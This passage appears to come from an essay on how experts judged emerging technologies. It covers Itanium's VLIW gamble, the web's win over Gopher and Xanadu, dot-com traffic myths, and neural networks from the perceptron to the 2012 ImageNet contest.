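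Itanium could also load data before the program reached the branch that decided whether the data was needed, and it dealt with any error from the load only if the program used the result. Another feature, predication, replaced some branches by attaching a condition to each instruction. The processor carried out the instructions on both paths and kept only the results of those whose condition was true. Smotherman reports a 1995 test in which predication cut the number of wrongly predicted branches in one program from 42 million to 6.9 million.

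These features helped more with branches than with data that arrived late, and there was already some evidence that hardware might do better. In 1990 Smith, Lam and Horowitz simulated five ordinary programs on two kinds of processor. One reordered instructions itself, while the other relied on a compiler, with some hardware help to undo wrong guesses. Smotherman gives the results, which average as follows.

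| Processor | Speedup with compiler scheduling | Speedup with hardware scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches two instructions at a time | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Fetches four at a time and can reorder loads and stores | 1.63 | 1.94 |

Compiler scheduling did slightly better on the smaller processor, but hardware scheduling gained much more from the larger one. Chips were getting larger every year, so the trend was unfavourable to compiler scheduling. The test was not conclusive, because it simulated only five programs and its processor lacked many of the features that HP later added.

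### Four years late

*Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* (Markoff and Lohr, 2002) reports that Intel and HP first planned to release Merced, the first Itanium, in late 1997. By mid-1998 the date had slipped to mid-2000. MicroDesign Resources, which published the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, judged in *Merced Slips to Mid-2000* (1998) that Merced might have led the field in late 1999 but could be "merely among the pack" about six months later. In August 1998, MicroDesign Resources (1998) argued that even an ideal chip of this type would be only a little faster than an ideal conventional one, and that a poor version could easily be slower. By then Intel and HP had moved their hopes to the second chip, McKinley, which they said would be twice as fast.

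Nobody outside the project could check such figures. Linley Gwennap had written in Microprocessor Report that the public knew nothing about Merced except a "few stale tidbits". HP's confidence came partly from a 1993 comparison of two simulated designs, in which its new design was more than twice as fast as a conventional one.

According to a popular story, usually attributed to Robert Colwell, Intel based its early forecasts on a few dozen lines of hand-written code. Colwell worked at Multiflow from 1985 to 1990 and was chief architect of Intel's x86 processors from 1992 to 2000, according to ACM SIGMICRO's *Oral Histories*. He knew VLIW firsthand but led the competing design at Intel. The story is weak evidence about Intel's forecasts as a whole, and they can be criticized without it.

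The forecast that turned out worst was the one about clock speed. Microprocessor Report (2000) explained that performance depends on three things:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction}}{\text{clock frequency}}$$

It called the lack of any claim that Itanium would have a high clock frequency surprising. Merced, the first Itanium, ran at up to 800 MHz. Intel's Pentium 4, an out-of-order x86 chip, went on sale in late 2000 at up to 1.5 GHz. To match its performance, Merced had to do 1.9 times as much work per cycle.

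Merced finally went on sale in mid-2001, and Markoff and Lohr report that it was slower than both its intended rivals and Intel's own Pentium chips. According to Abort Retry Fail, the Pentium 4 was faster at whole-number arithmetic, on which most business programs depend, and at moving data to and from memory, but Merced did well on scientific programs and transaction processing.

Itanium's problems had causes besides static scheduling. John Crawford, who led the Merced project at Intel, later said, "Everything was new. When you do that, you're going to stumble." The project's team of about 500 was also inexperienced. HP led the design of Merced's successor, McKinley, which had more cache and faster access to memory and fixed many of Merced's faults. By the time McKinley was released as Itanium 2 in 2002, Intel and HP had spent an estimated $5 billion.

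### AMD's way to 64 bits

Old software remained a problem even with a better chip. The x86 processors of the 1990s used 32-bit memory addresses, which limited them to 4 gigabytes. Large databases were outgrowing this limit, and 64-bit addresses would in effect remove it. Intel wanted customers who needed 64 bits to move to Itanium, which, as EEJournal points out, meant recompiling everything. Merced could run existing x86 programs, but much more slowly than an ordinary x86 chip.

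Intel's smaller rival AMD extended x86 instead. It kept the old instructions and added 64-bit versions of them, along with more registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on. With a 64-bit operating system, customers could run old 32-bit programs at full speed alongside new 64-bit ones, and replace the old ones gradually or not at all. AMD said the extension took only 2% to 3% more silicon. It announced the plan in October 1999, published the programmers' manual in August 2000 and launched the first chip, Opteron, in April 2003.

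Colwell's team at Intel had built 64-bit x86 circuits into the Pentium 4, but Intel disabled them to protect Itanium, according to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Former Intel CPU engineer details how internal x86-64 efforts were suppressed*. In 2004 Intel began selling 64-bit x86 chips that were compatible with AMD's. That year it also improved the software that ran x86 programs on Itanium, but The Register reported that the programs still ran only as fast as on a 1.5 GHz Xeon, Intel's x86 server chip. Intel was already selling Xeons with about twice that clock speed.

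### What the sales figures reveal

Customers bought 18,730 Itanium servers in 2003 and 33,623 in 2004, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. The 2004 servers brought in about $1.4 billion, a twentieth of what IDC had forecast, at an average of roughly $42,000 each. HP sold 76% of them.

IDC's later forecasts were lower but still too high. In February 2006 it expected sales to approach $6.6 billion in 2009. HP, which by then sold nearly all Itanium servers, took in about $3.5 billion from them that year.

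*Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium* (Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues, 2006), which contains that forecast, also has some of the best evidence on why customers bought the chip or stayed away. The evidence comes from a December 2005 survey of about 500 American computer buyers. About 46% of those who used HP-UX, HP's version of the Unix operating system, had bought an Itanium server, compared with 13% of those who were not HP customers. HP was ending its own processor line, PA-RISC, so its customers had to move anyway, and HP-UX was available on Itanium, while everyone else could stay with x86 and keep what they already had.

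This comparison suggests that after 2002 the installed base mattered more than the chip's speed. HP also promoted Itanium harder than other makers did, which must account for some of the difference. Among the 28 respondents who planned to leave PA-RISC for something other than Itanium, 28% cited a poor opinion of Itanium or HP as the reason and only 8% cited poor technology, although this group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

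### The defenders' case

Itanium's supporters had some good arguments. Itanium 2 was faster than Opteron at floating-point arithmetic, which made it attractive for scientific computing. Two-thirds of the Itanium owners in IDC's survey gave its performance the highest ratings, and fewer than 3% gave it poor ones. In Network Computing's *Despite Critics, Intel Says Itanium Chip Is Doing Just Fine* (2005), Intel reported that shipments had grown 170% in a year. That growth started from a low base, but Intel also reported that Itanium was earning more than a quarter as much as IBM's long-established Power servers.

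HP, Silicon Graphics and Compaq gave up developing their own 64-bit processors in favour of Itanium. *Itanium a cautionary tale* counts Compaq's Alpha and Silicon Graphics' MIPS, both capable designs, among the chip families that Itanium displaced. *HP's Struggle For Simplicity Ends at Intel*, written before Merced went on sale, cites published estimates that it would score about 45 on a standard test of whole-number work and 70 on floating-point work. The Alpha chip already on sale scored up to 39 and 68, and Compaq expected the next one to reach about 65 and 100.

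Intel gained less from these withdrawals than it had hoped, because many customers of the abandoned chips bought IBM, Sun or Opteron machines instead. In 2004 HP's Unix server sales fell by 10% while IBM's rose by 13%. From 2008 HP, Itanium's main buyer, paid Intel to keep the chip going for customers who depended on HP's operating systems. It paid about $440 million for the years to 2014 and about $250 million more to extend production to 2017. Itanium's dependence on this subsidy shows that it had not become the industry standard.

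### Signal processors and AI chips

VLIW did much better in chips built for narrower tasks. Texas Instruments introduced a VLIW family in 1997 for digital signal processing, or calculations on streams of data such as sound or radio signals. Qualcomm's Hexagon processors do similar work in many smartphones. Microprocessor Report (2003) noted that technology from Multiflow and its failed competitors still influenced new VLIW designs.

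Signal processing avoids most of the problems in the worked example. A simple sound filter might multiply each of the last 64 samples by a fixed weight and add up the results. It does the same 64 multiplications for any sound, so there are no unpredictable branches. The compiler can determine which data the filter will need next, and many signal-processing chips let the program place that data in fast memory in advance, so loads take a known time. Leaving out the circuits for reordering instructions also saves space and power, which matters in a phone.

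Neural networks are regular in the same way, because most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 in the standard way takes a billion multiplications, and their order does not depend on the values. Google trains and runs its AI models on its TPU chips, which have used VLIW instructions since their second generation. The programmable cores of Intel's Gaudi accelerators also use VLIW instructions. Old software is less of an obstacle for these chips because AI developers mostly write in high-level languages, and Google can recompile their programs for each new TPU.

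### The seven questions in 1999

In 1999 Intel made its first Merced test chips and chose the name Itanium. No customer could buy one yet.

| Question | Answer in 1999 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | For signal processing, yes | Texas Instruments had been selling VLIW chips for two years, but Itanium was not on sale |
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | No | Itanium's figures were simulations and analysts' estimates |
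| Is it gaining on its rivals? | No | Each delay brought its expected speed closer to theirs |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Partly | One compiler could serve many programs, but software firms had to recompile and test each one |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | Only with a large loss of speed | Merced would run x86 programs more slowly than x86 chips did |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Of VLIW, yes | Multiflow, Cydrome and Soviet engineers had, but only Intel and HP were designing Itanium chips |
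| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Sponsors | Intel and HP paid for Itanium's development |

These answers look worse than those for relational databases in 1979, and most of the evidence was public. A fair observer could still have expected Itanium to succeed, because Intel could afford to follow a poor first chip with a better one and had promised that McKinley would be twice as fast. IBM's DB2 had also started out slower than the product it was meant to replace.

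The support of other computer makers was more misleading. By 1999 HP and Silicon Graphics had decided to replace their own processors with Itanium, and most other large makers planned to sell it. They made these decisions before there was a chip to test, based on Intel's plans and reputation, but because they knew processors well, their support looked like independent confirmation. They also could not guarantee that their customers would switch to Itanium.

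## The web and its rivals Gopher and Xanadu

Unlike Itanium, which large computer makers backed before anyone could test it, the web was available to anyone on the internet from August 1991, when Tim Berners-Lee released its software. But most of the specialists who saw it that year thought it was badly designed.

Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, proposed the web in 1989 because the many kinds of computer there held documents that other kinds could not easily read. He had it working by the end of 1990. The web ran on the internet, the network that already connected computers at universities and laboratories, and it used hypertext, which is text with links to other text.

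Hypertext and programs for fetching files over a network existed before the web. In *World-Wide Web* (1992), Berners-Lee, Cailliau and colleagues gave the usual reasons nobody had combined them on a global scale: computers had no common way to name documents, request them or mark the links in them. The web provided a common way to do each of these.

### One click

Suppose the author of a history page wants to mention a library's page about an old map of Rome. The author writes:

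```
See the <A HREF="http://library.example/maps/rome.html">map of Rome</A>.
```

This is HTML, the web's page format, in which codes between angle brackets mark headings, paragraphs and links. Readers see only "See the map of Rome", with the last three words highlighted. The link contains an address. Its first part, `http`, names the protocol, or set of rules for requesting a document. Then come the name of the library's computer and the location of the document on it. When a reader clicks on the link:

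1. The browser, the program that displays pages, looks up the library computer's numerical address and connects to it.
2. The browser sends a request. In the earliest version of the protocol, this was a single line, `GET /maps/rome.html`.
3. The server, the program at the library that answers requests, sends back the text of the page and closes the connection.
4. The browser reads the HTML codes and lays out the page on the screen.

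The server does not need to keep a record of the visit, and the library does not need to know that the history page exists. Berners-Lee and colleagues noted that a server was usually simple to write because it needed no screens or menus of its own. A server could also give access to an existing system. One organization used this approach to make a collection of documents on its mainframe available to all its other computers without changing how it stored the documents.

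An address could also start with the name of an older protocol, such as `ftp` for file transfers, so web browsers could read material from people who had never heard of the web.

### When a page moves

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s, had a much more ambitious plan. His project, Xanadu, was to be a universal library that would keep every version of a document and automatically pay authors when others used their work. Wolf (1995), in *The Curse of Xanadu*, called it the longest-running vaporware (software promised but never delivered) in the history of computing. The software company Autodesk paid for some of the work. According to Vice's *what the first website ever says about the world wide webs*, the first website described Xanadu's code as due "any time now".

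Xanadu's links were meant to work in both directions, so readers of the map page could also find the history page that mentioned it. *Infrastructure-Agnostic Hypertext* adds that Xanadu promised links that would never break.

The difference matters if the library moves its page after a thousand strangers have linked to it. On the web, their links still contain the old address. The library can leave a redirect, an instruction that sends browsers to the new one. If it doesn't, readers who click on a link get an error message until the person who made the link finds and corrects it. The library cannot warn these people because it has no list of who they are.

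With two-way links, the library would have that list, because each new link would create a record at both ends. When the page moved, the library's server could tell the other thousand to update their records. But suppose each of those servers is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all of them at the first attempt is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten servers would miss the message, so the library's server would have to keep trying. All thousand would also have to run compatible software and accept changes from a stranger's computer.

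Nelson's design avoided these updates by giving each document a permanent identity that did not depend on where it was stored. Links could then stay the same, but every server would need a reliable lookup service to find each document's current location. Somebody would have to run and pay for that service indefinitely.

Berners-Lee considered two-way links. His design note *Topology* says they would show which links would break if a document moved, but it also raises the problem of adding a return link to a protected database. One compromise was to let authors make one-way links and have a separate program collect the reverse links later. Search engines eventually did this, and Google used the reverse links to rank pages.

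Two-way links were difficult but possible. Hyper-G, a system from Graz in Austria, had them and ran on the internet. Ingham, Caughey and Little describe in *Fixing the "Broken-Link" Problem* how it spread news of changes from server to server. But Hyper-G's servers had to cooperate, while anyone could start a web server without asking the owners of other servers. MITH, a digital humanities institute at the University of Maryland, argues that the web could grow only because Berners-Lee gave up control of the link database.

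### The rejected paper

Hypertext specialists considered two-way links essential, which helps explain why the Hypertext '91 conference rejected Berners-Lee and Cailliau's paper. Mark Frisse, one of the reviewers, later recorded a video message to Berners-Lee about the rejection. According to a description of the video that Raghav Agrawal quoted in an online discussion, Frisse had thought the web would not work on a large scale and broken links would produce a "spaghetti bowl of gotos". A goto makes a program jump to another part of its code, and programmers had learned that too many made a program impossible to follow. Better Posters' *Posters can change the world* reports that Frisse had recommended rejection and was happy to have been wrong.

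The rejection was less remarkable than it sounds. Bernstein (2002), who served on the conference's committee, was astonished in his first year by how many major papers from big laboratories and leading universities the conference turned down. The organizers let Berners-Lee give a demonstration, but there was no internet connection, so the audience could not see what was new about the web: a link could lead to a computer on another continent. MacManus, in *1991*, writes that the audience was more interested in the extra features of programs such as Apple's HyperCard.

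Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina heard a longer list of objections that autumn, when he telephoned a computer scientist to ask about the web. He recounts the call in ibiblio's *The Story Behind the WWW Hypertext 91 Demo Page*. The computer scientist, who was not one of the reviewers, complained that:

- links went only one way;
- servers did not communicate with one another;
- there were no central hubs;
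- servers kept no record of earlier requests;
- HTML misused the document standard on which Berners-Lee had based it;
- Berners-Lee was giving the web away, so it had no value.

Much of this was accurate. Links did break, and in 1994 the browser company Netscape had to invent cookies, small pieces of data stored by the browser, so that servers could recognize returning visitors. But it was wrong to assume that such faults would put people off.

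Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gave a similar explanation in a 1999 talk that also sorted many other computing ideas into successes and failures. His slides, *Computer Systems Research*, list reasons specialists in operating systems and networks had not invented the web. It looked too simple because the idea was old, though nobody had tried it. It also looked wasteful, although it was fast enough, and flaky, "but it doesn't have to work". A reader who finds a broken link is annoyed but can go elsewhere, while a bank can't accept a database that loses one payment in a hundred. Lampson also mocked the objection that the web would not scale by noting that it had grown "only from 100 to 100,000,000".

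Lampson gave this explanation after the web had succeeded, and many simple, wasteful and flaky systems have failed. It shows why experts underrated the web, but it would not have helped them choose between the web and Gopher, which was just as simple.

### Gopher's lead

A small team at the University of Minnesota wrote Gopher in about three weeks to give the campus a shared information system. A user chose an item such as "Libraries" from a numbered menu and got either another menu or a plain text document, possibly from a computer in another country. The team released Gopher in April 1991, and people around the world began setting up servers.

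In March 1992 both teams presented their work at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* reports that Berners-Lee suggested combining the two systems. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked at the web and declined. That August, Gopher's developers and users held their own conference. Prentiss Riddle wrote in a report on the conference that there were "orders of magnitude more Gopher servers" than web servers.

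The best traffic figures come from NSFNET, then the main American internet backbone. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* gives the web's share of NSFNET packets (the small units in which computers send data) for January 1993. Later figures come from mailing-list messages by Berners-Lee (*Latest NSFnet trends*, 1993), Richard Wiggins (*PS chart*, 1993) and Paul Phillips (1994).

| Date | Web | Gopher | Source |
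|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 0.002% | Not given | Lee |
| May 1993 | 0.143% | Not given | Berners-Lee |
| June 1993 | 0.276% | About 1.2% | Wiggins |
| Early 1994 | 1.843% | 2.455% | Paul Phillips |

In June 1993, Gopher carried more than four times as much traffic as the web, but by early the next year its lead had shrunk to a third. A chart in *WWW packet count info and history* (Sanders, 1994) shows the web ahead from April 1994. The web also passed file transfers a year later, according to *Merit's History* on Living Internet.

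These figures are approximate. Wiggins, who ran Michigan State University's Gopher service, warned that the figures left out the rest of the world and any server that did not use its protocol's standard channel. Berners-Lee pointed out that web browsers generated some of the Gopher traffic, though nobody knew how much.

Server counts were slower to show the change. About 75 web servers were registered in June 1993, and CERN says there were more than 500 by late that year. Lee reports 6,958 Gopher servers in April 1994, when the web overtook Gopher in traffic. *Who Killed Gopher?* cites a census from that year that counted 4,800 Gopher servers and only 600 web servers. The census's Gopher figure is lower than Lee's, which suggests it was already out of date when it appeared.

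### Why Gopher lost

Members of the Gopher team blamed much of its decline on a licence fee. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota, which was cutting budgets, announced that companies would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars to use Gopher. Many users felt betrayed because they had contributed code for free. Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, told MinnPost that the decision "socially killed Gopher".

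On 30 April 1993, CERN put the web's software into the public domain. According to CERN Courier, the release consisted of a basic browser, a basic server and a library of code that programmers could use to write their own software. Berners-Lee later explained that he could not ask people to pay because the web could contain everything only if everyone could use it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Brian Carpenter, who worked on networking at CERN, considered this release the main reason for the web's success (*The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, 2016).

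The fee did not drive users away from Gopher at once. Gopher's share of traffic doubled between June 1993 and early 1994, after the announcement. The fee may have done more harm by discouraging companies and volunteer programmers, an effect that would take time to appear in traffic figures.

Another explanation is Mosaic, a browser that Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They put the first version online in early 1993, and by 1994 people were downloading 1,600 copies a day. Mosaic could show pictures within a page of text and had a back button. In a January 1994 survey cited by Lee, internet users strongly preferred web browsers to separate programs for each service.

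The timing of the web's growth fits Mosaic's release better than it fits the fee. But Carpenter thought somebody else would soon have written a similar browser, which is plausible because programmers at several organizations were already working on browsers in 1992. Gopher had graphical programs too. Mosaic could read Gopher menus, so at first it made both systems easier to use.

The web's design let browsers display Gopher menus, because a menu is a list of links and can be shown as a simple web page. Gopher programs could not display web pages, because they had no way to show links inside a paragraph. By the 1994 census, someone with a web browser could reach all 4,800 Gopher servers as well as 600 web servers. Gopher's lead in servers therefore gave people little reason to avoid the web.

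John Levine, who wrote a popular internet guide in 1993, argued in *How Gopher Nearly Won the Internet* (2016) that this would have been enough even without the licence fee. The web was so general that it absorbed Gopher's links, FTP's files and the search functions of WAIS, a text-search system from Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine. Levine had more than twenty years of hindsight, but Berners-Lee and colleagues had made much the same point in 1992, when Gopher was far ahead.

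The web's generality made it easy to switch to, Mosaic gave people a reason to switch, and free code let others build on the web. All three came together within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Lee doubts that the outcome was inevitable, because the early text-only web was not obviously better than Gopher.

### The dot-com boom

Investors became interested in the web in 1995, when shares in Netscape, which Andreessen had co-founded, more than doubled in price on their first day of trading. By the end of the decade they were buying shares in internet companies that had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, then fell 78%, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002.

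People kept using the web throughout the crash. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that the number of internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about 1 billion in 2005. Amazon's share price fell by more than 90% from its peak, but its annual sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. Investors had overestimated how much money most of these companies would make and how soon, but they were right that the web would become part of ordinary life.

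They had also believed exaggerated figures about its growth. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would multiply each year by

$$2^{365/100} \approx 12.6$$

and by almost 2,000 in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that traffic was roughly doubling each year, which multiplies it by only 8 in three years.

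Earlier records support the slower rate. In *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!*, Horvath (1995) reports that NSFNET carried 5.9 billion packets in January 1991, 12.2 billion in January 1992, 24.0 billion in January 1993 and 45.3 billion in January 1994.

The 100-day figure had some basis in fact. In 1994, Sanders found that web traffic was doubling about every four months, while total traffic took a year to double. Coffman and Odlyzko thought total traffic had also briefly grown very fast in 1995 and 1996. But telecommunications companies planned as if the fast growth would continue, and they laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed.

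Percentages can mislead in the same way. Lee and MinnPost both report that web traffic grew by 341,634% in 1993, while Gopher traffic grew by 997%. The web's percentage is so large mainly because the web started the year as only the 127th largest source of traffic.

### The seven questions in 1993

| Question | Answer in 1993 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Beginning to | Physicists used it to find papers and documentation, and there were over 500 servers by the end of the year |
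| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | Yes | The NSFNET counts measured what people actually did |
| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Yes | Its share of packets rose from 0.002% to 0.276% in five months |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Yes | A new page was only a text file, and existing browsers could read it |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | Yes | Browsers could read Gopher menus and FTP files, and servers could publish existing databases |
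| Have independent groups built working versions? | Yes | Mosaic came from Illinois, and other groups had written browsers too |
| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Mostly sponsors | Public money supported CERN and Mosaic's developers, though organizations ran servers at their own expense |

The web does better on these questions than any earlier case, but Gopher would have done almost as well. In 1993 Gopher had more users than the web and far more servers, its traffic had grown elevenfold in a year, and anyone could add a document cheaply. The two differed most clearly on the fifth question. Gopher users could move to the web and keep all their menus, but web users who moved to Gopher would lose the links within pages.

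That was hard to see at the time, even for someone who knew all the systems well. Levine gave Gopher, the web and WAIS chapters of roughly equal length in the 1993 guide and thought WAIS was the future, because searching the full text of documents was so powerful. Search did become essential, but people came to use it through web pages.

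## Neural networks before 2012: written off, then revived

It took about three years for critics of the web to find out they were wrong, and much longer for critics of neural networks. Most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks around 1970 and again in the late 1990s, and many changed their minds only after an image-recognition contest in 2012.

A neural network learns from examples, whereas an expert system follows rules people have written. The network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its output. The weights hold what the network has learned.

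### Learning by small corrections

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, 1 and 2, and its output should be 1. (To keep the example simple, the unit outputs its total unchanged.) Its weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, so its output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. The training program then changes each weight by

$$\text{change} = \text{rate} \times \text{error} \times \text{input}$$

The rate is a small number that the programmer chooses, here 0.1. The first weight rises by 0.06. The second rises by 0.12 because its input is twice as large, which doubles the weight's effect on the output.

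| Corrections made | First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.220 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

This is a simple case of gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. A correction that reduces the error on one example can increase it on another, so the program takes small steps and goes through the examples many times. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes networks becoming gradually more accurate over thousands, or even trillions, of examples.

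### The perceptron dispute

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, described the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Its learning rule would always find weights that classified the training examples correctly, if such weights existed. Rosenblatt also made much bolder claims. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* quotes a prediction that people might one day send perceptrons to the planets as mechanical explorers.

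Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that suitable weights do not exist for some simple tasks. The usual example is "exclusive or", in which a unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit switches on when its total exceeds a threshold *t*. Either input alone must switch it on, so both weights must be greater than *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. The sum of the two weights therefore also exceeds *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

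An extra layer solves the problem. One hidden unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit can subtract the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert suspected that larger networks would be a dead end too, but had not proved it. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks through most of the lean years, told Communications of the ACM that the book left people thinking such devices were nonsense, although it "didn't actually say that".

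The sociologist Mikel Olazaran similarly argues in *Social Studies of Science* that the official verdict, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, became established because it helped legitimize the rival approach to AI, which later produced expert systems. Researchers closer to the subject had interpreted the evidence in several ways.

### Backpropagation

Training networks with hidden layers required a way to correct weights that do not connect directly to the output. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error. If raising a hidden unit's output by 1 would raise the final output by 0.5, the program multiplies the correction to that unit's weights by 0.5. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the network's inputs.

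Several people invented backpropagation independently. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says Paul Werbos probably developed the first proper version in 1974. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered it in 1981 but dropped it because it did not work well on the first problem they tried. They returned to it in 1985, and their 1986 paper started a new wave of enthusiasm.

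The repeated multiplication made networks with many layers hard to train. If each layer passes back only a quarter of the correction, a weight eight layers back receives 1/65,536 of it and hardly changes. Hinton says researchers typically started with weights that were too small, which made the corrections shrink this way.

### Out of favour again

By the late 1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines to neural networks. A support vector machine is a program that compares a new case with selected training cases and learns how much weight to give each comparison. Hinton concedes that support vector machines took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them.

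They also did almost as well on the standard test, MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues compared many methods on it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), and Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used it in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003).

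| Best error rate on MNIST | LeCun and colleagues, 1998 | Simard and colleagues, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Support vector machine | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The difference in 1998 was ten digits out of 10,000, about equal to the uncertainty LeCun and colleagues gave for their figures. The 0.8% error rate came from a modified support vector machine. The plain version got 1.4% of the digits wrong, which was still impressive because it used no knowledge about images. It would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way.

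The winning networks did use such knowledge. They were convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture to detect the same feature, such as an edge, anywhere in it. A five-by-five grid has only 25 weights, however large the picture is, while connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to each of 1,000 hidden units takes 784,000 weights.

The narrow lead did little to improve the field's reputation. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Many researchers thought training a network well took "arcane black magic".

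### Cheques and credit cards

Banks were using neural networks throughout this period. LeCun and colleagues at AT&T built a convolutional network into a system that found and read the amount on a cheque. Banks considered such a system worth buying if it read half of all cheques correctly, got less than 1% wrong and rejected the rest for people to read. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had made as many errors and rejected 31%, so the new system almost halved the number of cheques people had to read.

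NCR, an American maker of banking equipment, added the system to its cheque readers, and several American banks began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues say it read millions of cheques a day, although in their introduction they say millions a month.

Card companies used neural networks to detect fraud. The best-known product was HNC Software's Falcon. In the late 1990s, American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it. According to CU Times' *major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001), HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit card transactions. That figure probably came from the company, but both reports indicate that the technology was standard in the industry.

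### Two missing ingredients

In the lecture, Hinton says that computers in the 1990s were thousands of times too slow for neural networks to show their strengths, and that labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. It is unclear whether anyone could have known this in 2005.

Researchers had already argued that data mattered. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues trained their network on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits and found that it made fewer errors with more examples. They predicted that more data and faster computers would increase the advantage of neural networks. In 2003 Simard and colleagues wrote that the size and quality of the training set had the most influence on how well a system learned. They made extra examples by distorting existing digits to imitate an unsteady hand, which helped cut their network's error rate from 0.6% to 0.4%.

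The hardware had also appeared. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) proposed using graphics processing units (GPUs), which video games had turned into a mass-market product. A high-end card cost $200 to $500. The three wrote that "using dedicated hardware to do machine learning typically ends up in disaster." Such machines were expensive and soon obsolete, and one of the three had seen several of these projects fail.

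A GPU runs the same short program for every pixel of a picture, handling many pixels at once. Steinkraus and colleagues stored a network's weights as if they were a picture, so that the program normally used for drawing multiplied and added the weights instead. They had already described the idea in a patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, with a priority date of December 2003.

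Their results were modest. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4. Intel's optimized mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as a Pentium using that library. On a small network, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the card. An ATI card was faster than Nvidia's, but its arithmetic was too imprecise for training.

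Their forecast was more important than these speeds. They noted that GPUs were improving faster than ordinary processors and that new cards would run existing code, so the advantage would grow with each generation. The advantage grew as they predicted. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs without writing their calculations as graphics operations, and by 2009 researchers had trained some large networks up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor.

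By 2005, Simard, working at Microsoft, had helped identify both missing ingredients, but nobody knew how much of either a network would need. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or 15 years. But an observer in 2005 could not tell whether networks needed a thousand times more computing power or a million times more, or whether they would ever work well on photographs.

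### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. They had paid people over the internet to check the labels. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of the images for training, in 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. LeCun's best-known digit reader, from the late 1990s, had about 60,000 weights and took two to three days to train on one processor. The Toronto network had about a thousand times as many weights and took five to six days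 to train on two gaming GPUs.

The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

| Entry | Error rate in the 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| Toronto's winning entry | 15.3% |
| Second-best entry | 26.2% |

The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had also learned from extra ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2% and would still have won easily. Krizhevsky and colleagues had also improved the method by making each hidden unit output its total if that was positive and zero otherwise, so active units passed corrections back without shrinking them.

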